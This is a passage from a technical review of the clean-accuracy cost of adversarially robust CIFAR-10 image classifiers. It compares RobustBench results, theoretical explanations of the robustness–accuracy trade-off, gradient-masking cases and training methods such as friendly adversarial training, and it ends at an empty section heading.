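How much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends on which model it is compared with, so a figure for the loss means little unless that model is named. The WRN-94-16 that leads RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy, which is 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the same leaderboard and 5.8 points below the best CIFAR-10 classifier of any kind.

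### The choice of reference

The table shows how much clean accuracy four robust models lose relative to three ordinary ones. RobustBench lists an ordinary WRN-28-10 at 94.78%, while the architecture's designers reported 96.0% for it in 2016. The 99.5% figure in the table is the highest accuracy listed on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results.

| Robust model | Clean accuracy | Cost against 94.78% | Cost against 96.0% | Cost against 99.5% |
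|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 7.8 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 5.1 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Carmon's model has the same architecture as the ordinary networks at 94.78% and 96.0%, but its drop in clean accuracy is 1.2 points larger when measured against the second. That difference reflects only how well the ordinary networks were trained. The choice of reference matters most for the best robust models. For the WRN-94-16, the largest drop in the table is five times the smallest.

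Isolating the effect of adversarial training requires an ordinary network with the same architecture, training images and tuning as the robust one, but such pairs are rare. MadryLab's ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 95.25%, which is 8.2 points higher than that of Engstrom's robust model. Carmon's group trained an ordinary WRN-28-10 on the same 500,000 added images as its robust one, and it reached 96.4%, 6.7 points higher than the robust network. The WRN-94-16 has no published ordinary counterpart.

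Someone choosing a classifier has more reason to compare against the best one available. But its 99.5% clean accuracy depends heavily on a newer architecture and on training with huge collections of other images, so the gap overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

### VanillaBench

In July 2026, Bunzel made these comparisons for every robust model on RobustBench. The table shows the average costs on CIFAR-10 in percentage points.

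| Reference | l-infinity limit of 8/255 | l2 limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model (99.5%) | 12.0 (98 models) | 7.7 (20 models) |
| Ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture | 7.6 (96 models) | 3.5 (20 models) |
| Ordinary model with exactly the same architecture | 7.9 (41 models) | 4.0 (9 models) |

The ten most robust models at the l-infinity limit have an average clean accuracy 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. The average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those from 2024. Ordinary models had little room to improve, since the best already scored 99.37% in 2019. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the average loss in clean accuracy at 8/255 is 17.5 points compared with an ordinary model of similar architecture.

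These averages are taken across a leaderboard whose models differ in age, size and whether they were trained on extra images, so they don't isolate the effect of any one training method. The five-layer network with a provable guarantee loses the most clean accuracy, 54.8 points.

Many of the architecture matches are also inexact. Of the 96 matches at the l-infinity limit, 55 are proxies, where Bunzel found no published accuracy for the architecture and used a related one. For the WRN-70-16, the proxy is the much smaller WRN-40-8, at 95.34%, which makes large networks appear to lose less accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 appears to lose 2.1 points and their WRN-28-10 3.6, but 0.7 points of that 1.5-point difference come from the lower reference for the larger network. The same proxy is why an l2 model with 95.51% clean accuracy can appear more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.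 Among the l2 models with exact matches, the smallest loss is 0.84 points.

Leaving out the proxies raises the two CIFAR-10 averages by about half a point or less, but lowers the CIFAR-100 average from 17.5 to 14.0 points. This is only a rough check, because it also changes which models are averaged.

The paper contains other errors. It gives 93.57% as the best ordinary accuracy in 2018, although the WRN-28-10 had reached 96.0% two years earlier. The paper's best model "without extra data" has the same score as its best model overall, which suggests that Papers with Code doesn't label extra data reliably. Some captions contradict the tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, but the average is 87.49%. The tables seem more reliable, since their average clean accuracy for the ten most robust models, 93.65%, matches RobustBench's list.

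### MeanSparse

Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, and MeanSparse comes first with 75.28%. This modification, applied here to the trained WRN-94-16, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average values to try to remove more of the attacker's influence than of the useful information. It appears to improve robustness, and it lowers clean accuracy by only 0.08 points.

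The gain disappears under a better attack. An operation that flattens small variations can also flatten the gradient that an attacker needs. Evaluators therefore ran Auto-PGD with *backward pass differentiable approximation*, which leaves the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if the operation were a smoother function. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

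The same thing happened with two other networks. On a RaWideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the best known figure is 68.94%. For the CIFAR-100 network, which scored 42.66% before modification, RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% as the best known figure. On this evidence, MeanSparse adds no robustness and may remove some.

Ranking the models by best known accuracy instead of AutoAttack accuracy would hardly change Bunzel's result. One of the ten models would drop out because its best known accuracy is 64.20%, compared with 71.28% under AutoAttack. Replacing it with the next model would raise the average loss of clean accuracy from 5.9 to 6.0 points.

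### How common must attacks be?

Bunzel reports clean and robust accuracy separately and argues that any single score hides information. But someone choosing one model has to weigh the two. One way is to work out what share of inputs would have to be attacked before the robust model made fewer mistakes overall. This simple calculation uses published accuracies but doesn't come from any of the studies.

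Suppose that a share p of all images is attacked and that the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, as RobustBench's ordinary network does. The robust model loses c points of accuracy on the unattacked images and gains r points, its robust accuracy, on the attacked ones. The two models are equally accurate when (1 − p) · c = p · r, which gives

p = c / (c + r)

For Engstrom's model, this is 8.22 / (8.22 + 49.25), or about 14%.

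| Robust model | Ordinary model | Cost (c) | AutoAttack accuracy (r) | Break-even share (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, 95.25% | 8.2 | 49.25% | 14% |
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10, 94.78% | 5.1 | 59.53% | 8% |
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | best, 99.5% | 9.8 | 59.53% | 14% |
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | WRN-28-10, 94.78% | 1.1 | 73.71% | 1.5% |
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | best, 99.5% | 5.8 | 73.71% | 7% |

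If fewer than one image in a hundred is attacked and all mistakes are equally serious, every robust model in the table makes more mistakes than the ordinary one. But a mistake that an attacker chooses may do much more harm than an accidental one. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even share of attacked images, compared with the network that has 94.78% clean accuracy, falls to about 1.6% for Engstrom's model and 0.8% for Carmon's.

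The calculation also assumes that attackers know the network's weights. Attackers without that knowledge would fool the ordinary model less often, so attacks would probably have to be more common to justify the robust one.

### Bargains that turned out to be false

Several networks once seemed to gain robustness while losing much less clean accuracy. Zhang and Xu's network had 90.25% clean accuracy, and they reported 68.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Both figures were higher than those published for Carmon's model. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on Zhang and Xu's network, its robust accuracy was only 36.45%. Mustafa, Pang, Chan and their colleagues had claimed less robustness for their networks, which turned out to have almost none.

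| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as published | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |

High clean accuracy used to be a sign that a network's published robust accuracy was too high. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255, nine of which had clean accuracy above 89%. Eight of those nine, all but Carmon's, scored at least 15 points below their published robust accuracy. Of the 16 with lower clean accuracy, 15 lost less than six points. Some networks with low clean accuracy were also badly overestimated, such as the k-winners-take-all network, which had a clean accuracy of only 79.28% and lost 34 points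 at almost the same limit. High clean accuracy is no longer much use as a warning, because networks trained on generated images now exceed 93% clean accuracy and remain robust under AutoAttack.

The usual cause of such a collapse is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead the attack used to test it. For example, if the gaps between the logits are large enough, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD can't make progress.

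Croce and Hein tested a network by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. They then divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions. This restored the gradient, and even ordinary PGD found far more successful attacks. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 40.22%.

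Pang's network is the most extreme case. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but zero under Auto-PGD with the scale-invariant loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 35.82%.

Randomness can also mislead an attack, because the gradient changes each time the network runs. A randomised defence by Yang and colleagues had 87.2% clean accuracy and a published robust accuracy of 40.8%. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each attack step and reduced the robust accuracy to 18.2% in a test on 1,000 images.

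Not every drop in measured robustness involved misleading gradients. Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy was enough to reduce the accuracy of Chan's network to 2.06%, so the original test was probably just too weak.

RobustBench still lists four networks with AutoAttack accuracy between 0% and 1.35% and clean accuracy between 89.16% and 93.79%. VanillaBench counts them as robust models, which slightly understates the clean accuracy lost to robustness. Leaving them out would widen the average gap in clean accuracy between the robust models and the best ordinary model from 12.0 to 12.2 points.

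### Which classes lose most

Some classes also lose much more clean accuracy than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu et al., 2020) compared an ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 with one trained against PGD at 8/255. The table shows the two classes on which the ordinary network was least accurate and the two on which it was most accurate. The last row applies the break-even calculation to each class.

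| | Cat | Dog | Automobile | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Clean-accuracy cost, in points | 23.5 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 17.3% | 33.6% | 65.7% | 59.2% |
| Break-even share | 58% | 33% | 6% | 5% |

The cat class loses the most clean accuracy and gains the least robustness. The robust network is the better choice for cat pictures only if more than half of them are attacked. The paper's figure for clean error on cats varies between 32.8% and 34.8%, which makes little difference here.

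CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain why cats lose more accuracy than automobiles. Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training favours classes that are already easy. This is less clear relative to the original error, which roughly tripled for both classes. They therefore studied a case in which average accuracy barely changes, using two classes of normally distributed points with opposite centres. One class is more spread out and so harder to classify.

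An attacker can push every point towards the other class, so the best robust classifier places its boundary as if each class's centre had moved towards the other by the perturbation limit. This makes the classes overlap more, which shifts the best boundary towards the centre of the harder class. In the two-dimensional example that Xu and colleagues plotted, the clean error calculated from the formulas rises from 1.1% to 1.5% for the harder class and falls from 0.8% to 0.5% for the easier one. The model explains how robust training can move errors from one class to another, but not why all four classes in the table lost clean accuracy.

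Later studies seem to disagree on whether more robust models treat classes more equally. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by the average and found that this ratio generally falls as models become more robust. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) concluded that the disparity between classes grows with robustness. It examined 17 l2 models and scored each class by how far the network's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the most likely wrong one, which gives a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four.

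The disagreement is mostly about whether to measure the gap between classes in absolute or relative terms. In Engstrom's l2 network, the strongest class scored 0.258 and the weakest 0.024, a gap of 0.234 and a ratio of about eleven. In the model with the highest robust accuracy of the 17, the scores were 0.616 and 0.283, a larger gap of 0.333 but a ratio of only about two. The weakest class scored much higher in the more robust model, so it is hard to call that model worse for that class. Comparisons between models are rough, though, because these scores depend on how confident each network is.

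Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences between classes with Fair Robust Learning, which regularly measures each class's errors on held-out images. It gives more weight to classes with high clean error and trains with a larger perturbation limit on classes with high boundary error. The larger limit is necessary because giving more weight to a class's boundary error mostly lowers that error by raising the same class's clean error. The full method lowered the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 26.8% and its robust error under PGD from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

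The benefit looks smaller under AutoAttack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports an average robust accuracy of 48.17% for TRADES and a worst-class accuracy of 25.90%. Fair Robust Learning raised the worst class to 28.10% but lowered the average to 46.54%. The paper's distillation method, which softens the teacher's labels by different amounts for different classes, reached 50.25% on average and 31.00% for the worst class. With this method, the worst class's clean accuracy rose only from 67.60% to 68.10%.

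## Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Researchers have proved that robustness must lower clean accuracy on certain artificial problems, and others have argued that it need not do so on real images. Both sides rely on assumptions that CIFAR-10 may not meet. Several groups take positions in between, attributing the drop in accuracy to too little data, networks that are too simple, or a training loss with the wrong target. These explanations imply different results as training sets and networks grow.

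### A problem on which the loss must occur

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one reliable feature and d weak ones. The reliable feature equals the class with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

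Suppose that d is 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that η is 3/√d, or about 0.054. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 52% of the time, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier can therefore be very accurate using the weak features. But an attacker who may change each feature by 2η, or about 0.11, can make all the weak features look like those of the other class. That change is too small to flip the sign of the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1.

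The theorem says that against such an attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

If the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Using only the reliable feature gives 95% clean and robust accuracy, and no classifier can have higher robust accuracy.

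The factor of 19 arises because some attacked examples look just like unaltered examples of the other class. When an example of class +1 has a correct reliable feature, the attack makes its weak features point to class −1. It then looks the same as an unaltered example of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, so a classifier must give both the same answer. The first case is 19 times as common as the second, so each point of clean accuracy given up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

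The theorem covers every classifier, so neither more data nor a larger network can avoid the loss. It is still unclear whether real images resemble this problem. Tsipras and colleagues found some similarity in MNIST when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier used even weakly informative pixels, which the robust one ignored. Adding weaker features to an ordinary classifier raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

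CIFAR-10 also contains fragile features. Prach and Lampert kept only the directions in which its images vary very little and found that a network could still classify the images well, though not robustly. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint information. This doesn't show that the remaining information in CIFAR-10 is insufficient, whereas in the artificial problem it is.

People seem to be both accurate and robust, which suggests that images contain enough robust information for a classifier to be both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

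### Does the attack change the right answer?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the artificial problem itself. It argues that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, which by its definition must keep their true class. In a version with one weak feature, where p is 0.9 and η is 3, an attacker can move that feature from 3 to −3. Even if the reliable feature still points to class +1, the odds that an example with these values belongs to class −1 are then about seven million to one, so a classifier that answers −1 is making the best possible guess.

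The usual definition of robust accuracy still counts that answer as wrong, because it keeps the original label. Attacks at 8/255 sometimes erase the class of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the theorem may describe part of the problem on real images. The theorem doesn't apply to pictures that remain recognisable and that a classifier could identify from robust features.

### Distances between CIFAR-10 images

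Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues made the main case that the loss is avoidable in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the l-infinity distance between images of different classes, which is the largest difference in any single colour value. The smallest distance was 0.212 (about 54 of the 255 levels) between two training images, and 0.220 (about 56 levels) between a test image and a training image. Attacks are usually limited to changing each colour value by at most 8 levels.

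They then proved that if all possible images of different classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each picture to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacked picture is at most 8 levels from its original and at least 46 from any image of another class, so the attack never changes the answer.

Yang and colleagues also trained a WRN-40-10 with access to the test images. It reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack with a perturbation size of 0.031, about 8/255. An ordinary network design can therefore represent a classifier that is robust on these images. The result doesn't show how well the network would do on images it hadn't seen.

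The distances are weaker evidence than they appear. Two pictures are far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot, so two photographs of the same dog could also be 54 levels apart. The gaps between the collected photographs also don't rule out ambiguous pictures in between. When an attack turns a training picture of a horse into one that could pass for a dog, the altered picture is still at least 46 levels from every dog in the training set.

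Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test set, so high clean and robust accuracy on that set should be possible.

### Why training may not find such a classifier

The classifier in the proof requires knowledge of every image that could occur, whereas a real network learns from 50,000. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the training images. Much of that performance didn't carry over to the test images, where the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%.

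One experiment tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For TRADES with β = 6, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%, but clean accuracy rose only from 84.46% to 84.69%, compared with 93.81% for the ordinary network.

Prach and Lampert proved that a robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible to learn. In their problem, each example has many features that are randomly +1 or −1, and an unknown rule assigns a class to every combination of them. One additional feature also reveals the class, but it is so small that an attacker can erase it. A classifier can be accurate by using only this small feature, but to be robust it has to learn the rule. The rule can assign classes arbitrarily, so seeing the classes of some combinations gives no information about the others.

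With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can average more than about 50.6% robust accuracy across all possible rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

They also proved that if a classifier robust to l-infinity attacks exists, enough data always solves the problem. For images of CIFAR-10's size and the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, the guarantee requires 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. Real images are far more regular than this worst case, so they must require far fewer examples, but the proof that a robust classifier exists does not show how many.

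Computation may also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues had already argued that robust accuracy needs more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that a shortage of data can also make adversarial training lower clean accuracy. This can happen even when every altered example has the right label and the model can represent the true answer.

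Their simplest example is a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Each input has three numbers, and the target is their weighted sum, with true weights of 1, 0 and 1. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1), in which only the first weight is wrong.

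Adding an altered version of the input, (1, 1, 0), whose target is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the second number has a mean square of 10 in the test data and the first has a mean square of 1, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

For positive weights, the altered example raises the clean error whenever

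λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the first two true weights and λ₁ and λ₂ are the mean squares of the first two inputs. This also holds when one of the weights is zero, as here. The harm comes from the learner's preference for small weights, which ignores how much each input matters in the test data. If both inputs had a mean square of 1, the same altered example would halve the error. With enough different examples to determine all three weights, there would be no error at all.

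Robust self-training removes the loss in this setting. It trains a model to fit the labeled data, keep its predictions unchanged under every permitted alteration, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on unlabeled inputs. In the example, this gives weights of 10/11, 1/11 and 1, and the clean error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noise-free linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data, the method's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

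The result holds only partly on CIFAR-10. With the 500,000 images of Carmon and colleagues, self-training combined with plain adversarial training reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below the ordinary network's 95.2%. At smaller perturbation limits, however, self-training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training for every number of labelled images tested.

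For some kinds of image changes, training on the worst case doesn't lower clean accuracy, even without extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2 against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Its accuracy under such changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding self-training raised these to 75.1% and 95.8%.

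### Too simple a model

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposed that robust classifiers exist but have to be more complex than ordinary ones. In the first of its two examples, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 51% of the time. The sum of 100,000 such features almost always has the right sign, because it averages about 2,000 in the right direction and typically varies by only about 300. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000.

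No linear classifier can avoid this problem. One that uses a single feature has 51% clean and robust accuracy. One that adds up three features has 51.5% clean accuracy but only 13% robust accuracy, because the attack fails only when all three features indicate the correct class. A slightly more complex classifier solves the problem by rounding each feature back to +1 or −1 before adding them up, so clean and robust accuracy conflict only among linear classifiers.

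Rounding is an easy fix, so Nakkiran gave another example in which robustness requires a far more complex classifier. One small feature reveals the class, as in the problem of Prach and Lampert. The other features also determine the class, but only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. More training data wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in computing that function.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest why robustness might use up a network's capacity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The overlaps normally cause little interference, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, adversarial training reduced the overlap. With less overlap, a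 robust network would have room for fewer features, so it would need to be larger to match an ordinary one.

ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet showed indirect signs of the same effect. These experiments didn't test whether reduced superposition causes the loss of clean accuracy.

It is doubtful that capacity limits current CIFAR-10 networks. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that large networks can fit even randomly labelled images, and the network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test set was almost perfectly robust. But memorising a fixed set of images may take less capacity than learning a rule that works on new ones, so neither observation rules out Nakkiran's explanation.

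### A badly defined robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the training target. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being a cat, and a permitted change lowers that chance to 60%. A perfect model would report 90% and then 60%, but the usual robust loss would penalise it, because that loss uses the original picture's probabilities as the target for every permitted change.

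Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model with the true probabilities of the altered picture:

- usual robust error: max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′))
- SCORE: max over x′ of KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′))

where p stands for the true probabilities, q for the model's, x for the original picture and x′ for an altered one. In the example, the usual error of the perfect model is at least 0.226, while its SCORE is zero.

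Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so a trainer can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if a true distance measure replaces the KL divergence,

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where R is the usual robust error and C is the average, over all pictures, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the limit. Reducing R lowers the upper bound. But once R falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound, because the model's predictions are then smoother than the true probabilities. The group suggests this as a cause of robust overfitting.

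Plain distances worked poorly in practice, so they used the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two WideResNets were also trained on a million generated images, and their squared-error versions used a β of 4.

| Network and method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
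| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | squared error | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES | KL | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES | squared error | 88.57% | 63.74% |

The squared-error loss raised clean accuracy by about two points with TRADES and hardly at all with plain adversarial training. The KL figures for the WideResNets come from Rebuffi and colleagues' networks without CutMix. Compared with the versions on RobustBench, which have higher clean accuracy, squared error gains 0.8 points on both measures for the smaller network and nothing for the larger. However, the squared-error networks trained for half as many epochs, so longer training might increase the gains.

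The definition probably explains only part of the loss. If the true probabilities barely change within 8/255 for most pictures, C is small and the usual target is nearly right. SCORE also doesn't change how robust accuracy is measured as long as the most likely class stays the same. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of data can still reduce clean accuracy under their definition.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the training target matters. The researchers identified training images for which an attack could change the network's prediction using only a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. When they weakened the perturbations on these images during training, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy improved and its robustness hardly changed. Weakening them on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on images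 close to the decision boundary thus seem to lower clean accuracy without adding robustness.

### How far the decision boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied how far robustness moves the decision boundary. They compared the binary classifier with the lowest possible clean error to the one with the lowest possible robust error, allowing classifiers of any form. They measured the gap by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either classifier's region for a class lies from the other's region for that class.

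They proved that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the ideal boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. Two of them had earlier proved a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, ε^(1/(d + 2)) is 0.999 at ε = 8/255, so the earlier bound hardly shrank as ε decreased. The exponents in the new bounds don't depend on the dimension.

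The result still doesn't establish how much clean accuracy a CIFAR-10 network must lose. A small shift of the boundary could affect many images or none, depending on how many lie near it. The constant is also unknown, and for smooth boundaries it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The version for finite training sets requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-10, that number would have more than 9,000 digits with an exponent in the middle of the range the proof allows.

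Morris and colleagues also assume that the classes meet at the boundary and that examples can occur anywhere around it. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes, so the two results can't both apply to the same data.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers and contrast their own result with work on simple classifiers. The two results don't conflict, because the proof by Morris and colleagues doesn't allow the reliable feature to take only two values, as it does in the artificial problem used by Tsipras and colleagues.

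### What happens as data and networks grow

The table shows what each explanation implies for the clean-accuracy cost.

| Explanation | With much more data | With much larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features (Tsipras and colleagues) | the cost remains | the cost remains |
| Too few examples (Raghunathan and colleagues) | it disappears | little change without more data |
| Too simple a model (Nakkiran) | it remains unless the model also grows | it disappears |
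| Wrong target (Pang and colleagues) | part remains under the usual loss | part remains under the usual loss |

Studies conflict on how the amount of training data affects the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data was scarce, especially on MNIST, and that the loss appeared as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. These findings could both be right if the loss grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a model by Min and colleagues in which this happens for weak attacks, with the loss eventually falling to zero.

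Results with larger training sets suggest that robust networks lose clean accuracy at least partly because they have too little data. Carmon and colleagues used the same architecture, WRN-28-10, for their ordinary and robust networks, so the two can be compared fairly. When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the early-stopped TRADES network had 11.5 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary one. With 500,000 added images for both, the gap was 6.7 points. If fragile features explained the whole gap, more data shouldn't have reduced it by over 40%.

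Network size seems to matter less at the current scale. With EDM-generated images, replacing a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, raised clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. A network trained without adversarial examples might gain as much from the same increase. Size does matter for much smaller networks, some of which failed to learn at all under adversarial training.

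None of this rules out a small permanent loss of clean accuracy. A robust network's clean accuracy could level off below an ordinary network's because some attacks at 8/255 change an image's true class, or because the usual training loss has the wrong target. To find out, researchers would have to train matching ordinary and robust networks on the same increasingly large sets of generated images and see whether the gap in clean accuracy levels off above zero.

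## Can the clean-accuracy cost be reduced without losing robustness?

Lowering β in TRADES raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. A method improves on this trade-off if it raises one accuracy without lowering the other, compared with a network that has the same architecture, training images and perturbation limit. Extra training images can raise both, and the squared-error loss based on SCORE sometimes raises both slightly. Other methods change the attacks used in training or combine a robust network with an ordinary one.

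### Friendly adversarial training

Plain adversarial training uses the most damaging change that PGD can find. Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the mildest change that still makes the network misclassify the image. In practice, it stops PGD soon after the network first gets the image wrong. Zhang's group argued that training on the worst case is too conservative and can reduce clean accuracy.

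The WRN-34-10 released for friendly training has 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench. The TRADES network with the same architecture has 84.92% clean accuracy and about 52.7% AutoAttack accuracy, after allowing for its slightly smaller perturbation limit. Friendly training's clean accuracy is 0.4 points lower and its robust accuracy perhaps 0.8 points higher. With only one network per method, that difference could be due to chance.

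In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) retrained several methods five times each. Their method, SIP-AT, leaves the most informative parts of each training image unperturbed. PART, an earlier method, instead weakens the attack on the less important parts. The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

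| Training method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 74.39% / 28.40% | 83.85% / 45.52% |
| Friendly | 79.54% / 22.97% | 83.50% / 24.17% |
| PART | 79.99% / 34.89% | 78.48% / 33.84% |
| SIP-AT | 82.34% / 35.10% | 86.07% / 36.50% |

On the ResNet-18, friendly training raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 5.4 points. On the larger WideResNet, it lowered both. SIP-AT raised both accuracies on the ResNet-18, but on the WideResNet it raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 9.0 points.

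These results are weak evidence about any of the methods because the baselines are so low. Other groups get about 82% clean and 47% AutoAttack accuracy from a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, so SIP-AT's 35.10% is low. The WideResNet trained with friendly adversarial training has less than half the robust accuracy of the one Zhang's group released.

Friendly training did better against smaller changes. At 2/255, the friendly ResNet-18 was 3.1 points more robust than the plain one. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small changes are more dangerous because people rarely notice them. When they showed 330 people photographs of birds, the participants spotted more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255 but almost none of those altered at 1/255. Their argument applies only where a person checks the images, and their photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's.

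### Helper-based adversarial training

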